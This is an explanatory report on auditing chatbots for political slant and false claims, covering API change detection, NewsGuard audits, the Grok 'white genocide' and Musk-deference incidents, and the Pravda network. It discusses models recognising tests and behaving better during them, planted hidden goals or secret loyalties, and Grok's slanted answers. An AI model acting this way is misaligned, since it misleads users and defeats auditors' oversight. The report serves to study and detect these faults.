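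The cause remains unproven. The rise on Israel coincided with news about ceasefire talks in Gaza, and the rise on abortion coincided with a Texas bill that let people sue distributors of abortion pills. Dai and colleagues think OpenAI may have been responding to political pressure, but they acknowledge that randomness or an unrelated update could also explain the results. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no similar rise on Israel, which makes a company-wide policy less likely.

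### Why a single audit is not enough

Danaé Metaxa, one of the researchers behind AI Watchman, has since argued for much more of this work. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that one-off audits of language models fall short because the models are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalised.

Chatbot answers vary at random, depend on what a web search returns, and can change whenever a company adjusts the model or its system prompt. Many answers also disappear once the user has read them, and if nobody asked a model a question last month, nobody can find out now how it would have answered then. A researcher who wants to know what chatbots told voters before an election therefore has to start recording before the election.

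Models are also part of larger products, whose filters and search tools affect the answer. In NPR's test, for example, the AI summaries at the top of search results debunked false stories less often than the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Finally, many chatbots keep notes on their users and personalise their answers accordingly.

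These are good reasons to monitor continuously, but a schedule solves only the first two problems. AI Watchman sends its requests through an API, the interface software developers use, as a user with no history. The researchers approximate ChatGPT by combining results from the GPT models and the moderation endpoint, which leaves out ChatGPT's web search and memory.

Cost is another obstacle. Dai and colleagues estimate that running AI Watchman every week for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300 in API fees. Metaxa and Engler say researchers should repeat each prompt 15 to 25 times for reliable results, which would raise the cost to between about $168,000 and $358,000. Even then, if a model refuses a given page half of the time, 20 repeats would measure that rate only to within about 22 percentage points. An auditor can save money by repeating only the prompts whose answers have changed, but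 will then miss some changes that, by chance, didn't appear in the first run.

### Detecting undisclosed changes cheaply

An auditor could also use a cheap test to check whether a model has changed at all, and run the expensive questions only when it has. Before a model produces each token (a word or part of a word), it calculates a probability for every candidate. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these logarithms.

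The numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because a server processes many requests together. The method therefore compares averages from two periods. Suppose one candidate token averages −0.50 in the first period and −0.65 in the second, and another averages −1.20 and −1.10. The mean absolute difference is (0.15 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.125. A program shuffles the measurements between the two periods many times. If only 1 percent of the shuffles produce a difference at least that large, the p-value is 0.01, and the model has probably changed.

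Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. Its average AUROC was 0.915, and it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, has a separate endpoint for each provider's version of a model. However, only 23 percent of its working endpoints returned log probabilities.

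A second method needs only the model's text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", short prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply. With the model set to always choose the most likely token, most prompts produce the same reply every time, but a border input sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and the border input then always produces the same reply.

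The researchers find border inputs by sending a model many short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different replies. They then send five border inputs three times each at every check. If a border input has two equally likely replies, all three replies will match by chance a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). This will happen for all five inputs only about once in a thousand checks (0.25⁵). In tests on altered models, this method achieved an AUROC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text scored 0.61 at that price and cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

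Both methods found changes in commercial services. Log probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes in more than four months of monitoring 189 endpoints, and 34 of them affected open-weight models. The providers Lambda and Nebius told the researchers they could not share details. The border-input method found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days, and a public notice confirmed one of them. Chauvin explains in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

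Neither method can distinguish a slant introduced by the provider from a change of graphics cards. They also can't detect a slant that was there when monitoring began, or one that exists only in a product's system prompt. In 2025, Grok on X ran with altered system prompts on three occasions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. A monitor connected to xAI's API would probably have missed all three, because X adds its system prompt separately.

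Log probability tracking also casts some doubt on AI Watchman's finding about Israel. Chauvin and colleagues flagged no changes at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored in the second half of 2025. GPT-4.1 was apparently among them, since the team published a graph of its log probabilities from that August. GPT-4.1's extra refusals may therefore have been due to chance, or to a filter that a one-letter prompt would not trigger. A small change to the model could also explain them, since the researchers set their alarm to respond only to large shifts.

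### NewsGuard's audits of false claims

NewsGuard audits what chatbots tell people about the news. In its latest round, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), it tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims. It gives the results to people who fill in a form. In the previous round, chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time, according to the public summary of *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) put the rate at 35 percent in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier.

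That doubling overstates how much the chatbots' answers worsened, because the chatbots also stopped declining to answer. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that they declined 31 percent of the questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025. If every other response was a correction, the share of corrections also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. Among the questions that chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26 to 35 percent.

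Ten claims are too few to rank chatbots reliably. In August 2025, Claude repeated falsehoods in 10 percent of its answers and Gemini in 16.67 percent. Every published score was a multiple of one-thirtieth, which is consistent with three prompts for each of ten claims, so Claude failed three times and Gemini five. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 3 to 26 percent for Claude and from 7 to 34 percent for Gemini. They should be even wider, because a chatbot that repeats a false claim in response to one prompt will probably repeat it in response to another.

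Changes over time are also uncertain. If the January round also used 30 prompts per chatbot, a fall from 35 to 28 percent would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time, even if the answers were independent. NewsGuard also chooses new claims from current news, so one set may be harder than another. An auditor who wants to measure a trend should keep some claims the same from round to round.

When NPR tested chatbots and search engines with claims from NewsGuard, Google called the questions "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use, and DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Google also objected that many of the responses marked as failures contained useful context and links. The first objection is fair if someone reads the failure rate as the share of all answers that are false, but a test of whether propaganda gets through has to use propaganda. On the same questions, the chatbots left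 false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

The choice of claims matters more than their number for detecting a campaign. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard takes its prompts from its own database of false claims. The audit therefore misses falsehoods that fact-checkers haven't recorded, including those that only the chatbot tells. It also can't show a slant without matched claims favoring different sides.

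### Simulated accounts and donated conversations

Without the developer's help, auditors can learn about personalisation and ordinary use by creating accounts that behave like particular kinds of user or by asking real users to donate their conversations.

An auditor who simulates users might open 200 accounts and have the same conversations about recipes and holidays on each, mentioning a Taiwanese background on half of them and a Japanese background on the other half. Once the chatbot has had time to save notes, the auditor uses every account to ask the same questions about Taiwanese politics. The two groups differ only in their stated background, so any consistent difference in the answers probably comes from that.

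The method is suited to detecting a slant aimed at one group of users. In the earlier example, 11 percent of answers to the targeted group contained errors in one side's favour, compared with 1 percent for everyone else. With roughly 85 accounts in each group, an auditor would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, by the formula used for flagged conversations. But the auditor has to guess which trait the model responds to and how people with that trait talk, and a few scripted chats about recipes reveal much less about a user than two years of real conversations.

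Companies may forbid such accounts in their terms of service. Metaxa and Engler point out that some social media companies have taken legal action to discourage public-interest research, and they want legislators to protect people who audit language models or study their users.

Donated conversations show what the chatbot told real people, including what it brought up unprompted, but even a large donation drive may collect too few to be conclusive on a single topic. Suppose that 2,000 people donate 100 conversations each, and that one conversation in 500 concerns Taiwanese politics. That leaves 400 relevant conversations. If each contains five checkable claims and 2 percent of the claims are false, the auditor has 40 errors. Even if 26 of them favored one side and 14 the other, the difference could be due to chance.

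Donors are also unlikely to be typical users. People who suspect a chatbot of bias have more reason to take part, and they may send only the answers that annoyed them. The auditor should ask for complete histories, but many people will be reluctant to hand over conversations about their health or marriage. Public collections of conversations avoid some of these problems. Chauvin and colleagues, for example, used LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains real conversations with many models, to imitate normal traffic. But past conversations can't show what a chatbot is telling people now.

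| Method | Personalisation | Real use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled questions | None, if the auditor uses an API or a new account | None, because the auditor writes the questions | Misses subjects that nobody thought to test |
| Simulated accounts | Only for the traits that the auditor simulates | Imitated | The scripts may not resemble real users |
| Donated conversations | As the donors experienced it | Real, but only for people who volunteer | Few conversations on any one topic |

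The methods work best together. If donated conversations suggest that a chatbot favours one candidate when it talks to pensioners, an auditor can test this with simulated pensioners and a control group. If the slant appears there too, she can add the questions to the weekly schedule and see when it stops.

### When a model recognises a test

An audit relies on the model answering the auditor as it answers everyone else. The model might recognise a test and behave better during it. A company could also recognise an auditor's requests and treat them differently, a risk that Chauvin and colleagues discuss for their own method. Requests to repeat an entire Wikipedia page, or hourly messages containing only the letter "x", could stand out because few ordinary users send them.

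This mostly affects clean results. Slanted answers in a test are still evidence against a model, unless the test itself provoked them. A clean result is weaker evidence the more often the model recognises the test. Suppose a chatbot has a 10 percent chance of being slanted, and an audit catches 80 percent of slanted models but wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones. A slanted model that recognises the test behaves like a sound one.

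| How often a slanted model recognises the test | Chance that a slanted model is flagged | Chance of a slant after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 2.3% |
| Half of the time | 42.5% | 6.3% |
| Always | 5% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the audit has told the auditor nothing, because she is as uncertain as when she started.

A model that detects a test may behave differently than it does with ordinary users. Developers face this problem too, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats a model's awareness of being evaluated as one of the issues to settle before the company can rely on its assessment of that model. An outside auditor has fewer ways to settle it because she can't look inside a closed model. She can make her questions resemble ordinary ones, vary the wording and spread them over many accounts. She can also compare the answers with conversations donated by users on the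 same subject. If the chatbot is even-handed in the test but slanted in the donated conversations, she has reason to suspect that it detected the test, although the donors may have asked different questions.

A company can also spoil a test without deception, by fixing the answers to published questions. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said some of its responses had already been updated. Users who ask those questions benefit, but auditors can no longer use them to tell whether the products have improved in general. Publishing a correction may not be enough to fix an answer. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated misinformation both before and after it published articles about the claims.

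The best protection is to keep some questions secret and publish them only after retiring them. If a chatbot does much better on the published questions than on equally difficult secret ones, its score on the published questions is no longer a good guide to its other answers.

### Who has a duty to look

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to prohibiting a model-run campaign. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

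The ban covers techniques that have this effect, even if it isn't their objective. That should make it easier to apply to a slant nobody planned, although lawyers could argue over the word "purposefully". The requirement of a harmful decision is harder to meet. A chatbot could persuade 10,000 people of a false story about a petition without leading any of them to do anything a court would recognise as significantly harmful. Article 5 also doesn't require anyone to run the kind of test that would find such a slant.

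The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more useful for that purpose. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Metaxa and Engler explain that the code requires developers of large models to mitigate the potential for harmful manipulation, which could include manipulation of political answers. A developer can hardly mitigate that potential without first measuring it, and Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation show one way to measure it. But a developer could meet this requirement by testing how persuasive its model is when told to manipulate, without checking whether its everyday answers favour one side.

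American law requires less. Metaxa and Engler cite a review by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, which found that states had proposed but not enacted laws on election misinformation from chatbots. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including whether they use outside assessors, but it does not require an independent audit. It defines such risks in terms of mass casualties or at least a billion dollars of damage, so a slanted chatbot would not normally qualify.

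Developers' commitments focus on similar dangers. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. The first, from February 2026, covers four categories: sabotage by AI models, automated research and development, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production. Sabotage here means that a model misuses its access within an organisation in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic also considers in the report whether a model might undermine decisions in major governments, and it audits its models for dangerous goals. Those audits could uncover a model that deliberately misleads the public, but they are less likely to find a slant that comes from training data rather than a goal. Anthropic states that other teams and policies deal with risks outside the four categories, and its published test of political even-handedness is an example.

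Companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs in their safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September.

### When the auditor might benefit from a slant

A developer may gain from a slant that favours its products, its owner or a government it wants to please. It has little reason to publish evidence of one, and outsiders can't easily check a claim that it found nothing. Government auditors would have political interests of their own. In July 2025, the Trump administration announced that federal agencies would buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". China requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values". Dai and colleagues note that rules like these shape what companies let their models say. A government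 that writes such a rule and also judges whether a model is neutral could treat a slant in its own favour as compliance.

In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that every American institution now able to evaluate leading models belongs to the executive branch. These agencies have good reason to look for a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign power, but none to look for one that favours the president or other executive officials.

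The executive branch also has a lot of power over developers. It awards contracts (the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies in 2025), licenses exports of chips and enforces competition law. Dillingham and colleagues argue that companies might introduce a slant without being asked, hoping for faster approvals or better contracts. As a precedent, they cite the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court found that pressure unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

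This argument is about incentives. The essay presents no evidence that an American agency has planted or overlooked such a slant, but the incentives are strong enough to justify a second auditor. The essay proposes that Congress create a technical team outside the executive branch, with legal authority to test the models that government offices use and a duty to report to Congress and, where possible, the public. Until then, it recommends that independent researchers test the commercial versions, which many officials also use.

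A congressional team would have conflicts of interest too. The president's party often controls Congress, and a majority could cut the team's budget or choose its questions. It therefore makes sense to use several auditors who would benefit from different findings, such as a congressional team, a foreign regulator and a university. If they all publish their questions and raw answers, each can look for slants that the others would rather not find.

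Independent auditors also need money and access. Metaxa and Engler ask companies to make research cheaper, and ask foundations, universities and a future administration to pay for shared monitoring systems. Company discounts would help with API fees, but a company that knows which accounts belong to auditors can easily recognise their tests. Auditors can avoid that problem by using outside funding to pay for ordinary accounts. Chauvin asks providers to return log probabilities where this doesn't help competitors copy a model, and to disclose every change to a model or the hardware and software that run it, since neither would burden them much.

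Even a well-funded auditor may fail if she can only query the model. Dillingham and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and challenged teams to find it. The teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query it did not.

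## Tracing a slant to its cause

Once a developer has established that a chatbot's answers favour one side, it needs to find the cause, because the wrong remedy will leave the slant in place. The remedies also take very different amounts of time. The developer can restore the previous system prompt in minutes and block a website in an afternoon, but retraining a model may take months.

A chatbot's answer depends on the web pages it finds, its system prompt, any notes on the user, and the model itself. An investigator can change these one at a time and repeat the same questions. She should first save the retrieved pages, the prompt and the exact model version, since any of them may change before she finishes. It then makes sense to start with the parts that are easiest to switch off and leave the model's training until last.

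She also needs enough errors to tell whether the slant has gone. If 65 percent of the errors favour Beijing, and honest errors would split evenly, the formula used earlier for flagged conversations gives about 170 errors with the suspected cause in place and another 170 without it. If 2 percent of the chatbot's claims are false, she must grade about 8,500 claims for each condition.

### Switching off search, instructions and memory

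The investigator first turns off web search. If the slant disappears, the chatbot was probably repeating what it had read. But the model may also have selected only one side's sources, in which case the preference comes from the model itself. To check, the investigator can turn search back on and supply a fixed set of pages, with equally unreliable ones from each side. If the chatbot accepts the claims from both sides, it is bad at judging sources. If it accepts only the claims that favour Beijing, the pages can't fully explain the slant.

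A slant can also seem to shrink when it hasn't. Without search, a chatbot may decline to discuss recent events, which leaves no claims to count. It may also guess more, as in this hypothetical example.

| Per 10,000 claims | Errors favouring Beijing | Errors favouring Taipei | Share favouring Beijing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search on | 130 | 70 | 65% | 60 |
| Search off | 330 | 270 | 55% | 60 |

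Turning off search adds 200 wrong guesses in each direction. The share of errors favouring Beijing falls by ten points, but the chatbot still makes 60 more errors for Beijing than for Taipei. The original slant is intact, but the investigator would miss this if she looked only at the share.

Next, she restores search and removes the system prompt. If the slant disappears, she has to find which lines caused it, because the prompt also sets the chatbot's tone, identity and use of tools. She can put back half of the prompt, see whether the slant returns, and keep halving the part that causes it. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions a system prompt for Claude that ran to 17,000 words, or perhaps 1,000 sentences. Ten rounds of halving would be enough to find a single responsible sentence in a prompt of that length, but the method fails if the slant depends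 on two sentences in different halves. Outsiders can often avoid a product's prompt by using the API, although the API version may differ from the product in other ways.

The third test is to clear the chatbot's notes on a user. If the slant disappears, the chatbot may have been agreeing with opinions in the notes, or it may have been treating a certain kind of user differently. To find out which, the investigator can copy the original notes to a new account and reverse the user's opinions without changing her age, job or nationality. If the errors now favour the other side, the chatbot was agreeing with her. If they still favour the same side, it is probably responding to who she is.

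### Comparing versions and examining the model

If the slant remains after all three tests, the cause is probably in the model. The investigator can run the same questions on earlier versions, with the same pages and prompt, to find the first version that shows the slant and so learn which update to examine. But a single update may include new training data, new raters and new safety rules, so knowing the update alone rarely identifies the cause.

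She should also test the base model, which is the model before fine-tuning. If the base model already has the slant, the slant must have come from the first round of training. If it doesn't, fine-tuning is the likely cause, although fine-tuning can also bring out a tendency that the base model rarely showed. The comparison is awkward because a base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. One solution is to give both models the beginning of a sentence about the petition and compare the probabilities each assigns to a true and a false ending.

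The investigator next searches the training data for the false claims in various wordings, notes who published them, and runs the same search for a matched control. Finding a claim does not prove that it caused the slant, since data drawn from much of the web contains almost every popular falsehood. The stronger test is to train small models with and without the suspect text, as Waight and colleagues did with state media. Finding nothing doesn't rule out the data either, because models can pick up a trait from examples that never mention it. If the investigator suspects a person, records of who changed the data or the training code may help more than the text.

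The last step is to examine the model's internal representations. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found the part of Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it, and the resulting chatbot brought up the bridge in response to almost anything. An investigator could instead weaken the representations that are unusually active during slanted answers, then check whether the slant fades while other answers stay the same.

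It is hard to tell favouritism from knowledge by examining a model's internal representations. Any model that can discuss a politician must represent him somehow, so the investigator needs to compare that representation with those of politicians of similar prominence. Deception probes need the same kind of control. Even a convincing result would show only how the model produces the slant and would leave open who put it there.

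### What each cause predicts

The table assumes a single cause and shows whether the slant should remain after each change.

| Cause | Search off | System prompt removed | Notes cleared | Earlier version, all else the same | Base model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluted web pages | Disappears | Remains | Remains | Usually present | Absent |
| Instruction in the system prompt | Remains, unless it concerns search | Disappears | Remains | Usually present | Absent |
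| Notes on the user | Remains | Remains | Disappears | Usually present | Absent |
| Fine-tuning | Remains | Usually remains | Usually remains | Absent before that training | Absent or weak |
| Unbalanced training text | Remains | Remains | Remains | Present if trained on similar text | Present |
| Planted secret loyalty | Remains, unless a web page contains the trigger | Remains, unless the prompt contains the trigger | Remains, unless the notes contain the trigger | Absent before someone planted it | Depends on when someone planted it |

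Real slants may have two causes. If a chatbot learned a falsehood in training and can also find it online, neither turning off search nor retraining alone will stop it from repeating the falsehood. The investigator should therefore also add the suspected cause to a system without the slant. If adding the suspect prompt to a neutral chatbot makes it slanted, the prompt is enough to produce the slant, even if other causes also contribute.

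As far as is publicly known, nobody outside the companies has carried out the whole sequence on a commercial chatbot. In the best-documented cases, people identified the cause from a few tests, the timing, or what the company admitted.

### Grok and "white genocide"

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok, which replies publicly on X when someone tags it in a post. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about other subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes how Grok gave a baseball podcast the player statistics it had asked for, then went on to discuss attacks on white farmers. SpaceDaily reports a similar reply to a user who had asked how many times HBO had changed its name.

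Users noticed within hours because the topic was so out of place, and the pattern of replies ruled out several causes. Web pages about baseball would hardly mention South African farmers, and saved notes could not explain why so many unconnected people received the same digression. The replies began suddenly and stopped within hours, which fits an edited prompt much better than a retrained model. According to Platformer, two computer scientists pointed to the system prompt because editing it is the quickest way to change a chatbot's output without regard for side effects.

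xAI confirmed this theory late the next day. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) adds that someone had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI reversed the change, and with the timing this makes the prompt a convincing explanation, although outsiders had to rely on the company's account of the edit.

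Grok had given much the same explanation. It told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, and it showed the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the altered text. These replies were weak evidence because chatbots invent things and Grok can read posts on X, where people were already speculating about its prompt.

The person responsible and the motive remained unknown. Musk often shares claims about violence against white South Africans, which made people suspicious but does not prove who edited the prompt. An edit in February had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, and xAI had blamed a new employee who came from OpenAI. Around the time of the May incident, Grok also questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI did not say whether the same edit was responsible, according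 to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

This incident nearly meets the definition of a model-run campaign, though it was very short. Grok pushed many users towards one idea that they had not asked about. In at least one reply, however, it called the claim "highly debated" without endorsing it, so that reply misled mainly by presenting a conspiracy theory as an open question.

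xAI promised stricter reviews, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and public copies of its system prompts. Published prompts let outsiders look for instructions that favour one side, as long as the published text is the text the product actually uses.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

The next case, in July 2025, was harder to explain because the prompt contained no suspicious instruction. Soon after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of the answer's 64 citations concerned Musk's views.

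In *Grok*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes reproducing the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported and requested a one-word answer. The steps shown in the app included a search of X for Musk's posts on the conflict, and Grok answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

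Two comparisons narrowed down the cause. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ignored the request for a single word, searched more widely and produced a table of arguments for each side. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) mentions that a question about the best type of mango, used as an informal control, prompted no search for Musk. The behaviour therefore seemed to depend on asking Grok for its own opinion on a sensitive subject.

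Grok also output its system prompt when Willison asked for it. The prompt did not mention Musk and included an instruction to consult sources representing all sides. Willison's best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so it used his views to guide its answers. xAI later gave nearly the same explanation and called the behaviour undesirable.

The simple removal tests could have pointed to the wrong cause here. With search off, Grok could not have looked up Musk's posts, so search would have seemed responsible. The prompt began by identifying the model as Grok 4, built by xAI. If removing that line had stopped the behaviour, the prompt would have seemed responsible, even though the line is harmless and the odd inference came from the model. If removing something makes a slant disappear, the slant depends on it, but the fault may lie elsewhere.

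xAI's response reflected this. Within days it had added an instruction that answers should come from Grok's own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A comment in the prompt also said that a fix to the underlying model was in progress. An instruction can suppress a tendency without removing it, so the tendency might return in a product that uses the same model with a different prompt.

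A related fault had a different cause. Grok had no surname, so when users asked for it, Grok searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". To stop this, xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, in a line quoted by Willison (2025). The company later extended the line to cover cases where users explicitly asked Grok to search.

It is still unclear whether xAI caused the deference to Musk on purpose. Willison thought there was a good chance it was unintended, and the prompt supports this view. But the behaviour could also have come from fine-tuning, and xAI had not published a technical document on how it trained Grok 4. These tests also did not establish how far the searches shifted Grok's answers. Measuring that would require many questions on which Musk's position differs from what Grok would otherwise say.

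### Data voids and polluted sources

Many slants arise without a fault in the prompt or a preference in the model. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) uses the term "data void", taken from Microsoft researchers, for a subject on which reliable information is scarce or missing. A chatbot asked about such a subject may find only a few bad pages. Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot whom Russian state media invented and reported killed in Ukraine in January 2025. Almost nothing else online mentioned anyone of that name, and chatbots from Meta and You.com repeated the story. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, which news organisations had covered extensively, every chatbot except DeepSeek's correctly blamed Russia.

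The BBC reporter Thomas Germain deliberately created a data void when he published the false claim about his hot-dog eating. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* describes how he used it to present himself as the champion hot-dog eater among journalists. Because he had made up the claim, he knew where the chatbots must have found it, and they repeated it within a day, too soon for anyone to have retrained them. This case has the clearest evidence of a cause in this section, but it does not show how often chatbots accept false claims on subjects that other people write about.

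A fake video about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, shows the same weakness in an election. The video appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began, and falsely accused him of sexual misconduct. IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026) reports that researchers from Graphika, Alethea and Clemson University tied the network behind it to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. More than 850,000 people watched the first post within a day, before X removed it.

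The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a test that NewsGuard ran almost 24 hours after the video appeared. When asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse, Google's Gemini, its AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. Models take months to train, so the claim could not have come from their training data and probably came from search. But the pages that AI Overview cited did not mention the accusation. An investigator who relied on those citations would have looked in the wrong place, so she needs a record of every page the system retrieved.

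The makers of the video may have been aiming at voters on X rather than at chatbots, and benefited when search tools picked up the claim. The test also can't show whether Google's and Microsoft's tools favour Republicans, because it had no matched control, such as an equally new false accusation against a Republican. If the tools would repeat both accusations, the remedy is to warn users when a breaking story has few reliable sources. Both companies had announced election safeguards in September.

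### How far the Pravda network reaches chatbots

The Pravda network probably targets chatbots. John Mark Dougan, an American who spreads Kremlin propaganda, told a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". How well this works is disputed.

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims a third of the time, often citing Pravda articles. Euronews (2025) reports a later NewsGuard audit in which six chatbots presented one false claim as fact, and several linked to Pravda sites. By contrast, researchers who tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 found that only 5 percent of responses repeated disinformation, and they saw little evidence that Russian outlets had successfully groomed the models.

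The choice of chatbots may explain part of the gap. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, Inflection's chatbot gave false answers 57 percent of the time and Perplexity 47 percent, according to Axios, while Claude gave them 10 percent of the time. An average over ten products can therefore look much worse than an average over four of the best known. NewsGuard also includes leading prompts and prompts designed to get around safeguards. It has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells data that AI companies can use to block false claims, though that does not make its results wrong.

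When a chatbot repeats a claim from a Pravda site, the site may not be the cause. The network mostly republishes material from Russian state media and other propagandists, so the same falsehood is usually available elsewhere. In May 2025, NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated the false stories and cited other Russian propaganda instead. This is close to a test of what happens when the network is removed, and it suggests that blocking the network alone would not stop chatbots from repeating the stories.

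A more recent example has the same difficulty. Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot and the fake Meloni quotes* reports a NewsGuard test of the false claim that 450 Ukrainians die every month crossing the river Tisza to avoid the draft. Ukrainian officials had put deaths on all the country's borders at 70 in four years. Eleven of the nearly 300 sites then in the network amplified the claim. These copies show how the claim spread, but they don't show which one a chatbot read.

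A developer could settle the question for its own chatbot by hiding the Pravda network's sites from search and counting how many false answers disappear. It could then hide the sites that the network copies from. If the chatbot still repeats the falsehoods with search off, the developer would have to look in the training data, which NewsGuard can't inspect. The cause may also differ between languages. Tests by The Times of London and a Nordic research centre found chatbots especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages, where reliable material is scarcer.

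### A product built to slant

Uncensored AI came to public attention because conservative influencers posted its answers on X. Mediafax reports that they shared screenshots with audiences of millions, including answers that blamed Israeli agents for the killing of the commentator Charlie Kirk and said the attempts to assassinate Trump were staged. After NewsGuard investigated the chatbot, Euronews tested it with European conspiracy theories. It described the "Great Replacement", the idea that elites are using immigration to replace Europe's population, as a real policy.

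The direction of these errors fits a product designed to lean that way. Its makers may also have removed the safeguards from an ordinary model and left it to agree with whatever its users suggest. But missing safeguards may not fully explain the slant, because the unguarded GPT-4o in experiments by Costello and colleagues argued for whichever side it was told to.

Neutral questions and matched controls would help separate the two explanations. An unguarded model should accept conspiracy theories popular on the left as readily as those popular on the right, and should answer neutral questions much as other models do. If Uncensored AI fails both tests, the next step would be to run the underlying model without the product's system prompt. If the slant disappeared, the operator would be responsible for it. If it remained, that would point to fine-tuning or the original model. The available accounts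 describe what the chatbot said but do not report such tests.

xAI had a reason to fix Grok because the incidents embarrassed it, but a company that advertises freedom from mainstream views may lose customers if it corrects the slant. The people most likely to be misled may never have used the product, since a screenshot of its answer can look like confirmation from a neutral machine.

### What made the Grok cases visible

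The "white genocide" replies were public, so anyone who received a strange answer could look up what Grok had told other people. A typical reply reached few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) collected 452,045 of Grok's posts from March to May 2025, and the median reply in the sample it analysed had only 44 views. But only a few people need to compare an answer about baseball with one about HBO to notice that both turn to South Africa.

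Researchers can make the same comparison systematically. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) gathered more than a million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and early October 2025. In most months, including May, they sampled up to 300 conversations from every six-hour period. If Grok had brought up South Africa in 5 percent of conversations during one period, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 cases, compared with almost none on a normal day. But outsiders have to collect the posts quickly. Someone deleted many of Grok's replies after the May incident, and Migliarini and colleagues warn that removals may have left the worst examples out of their collection.

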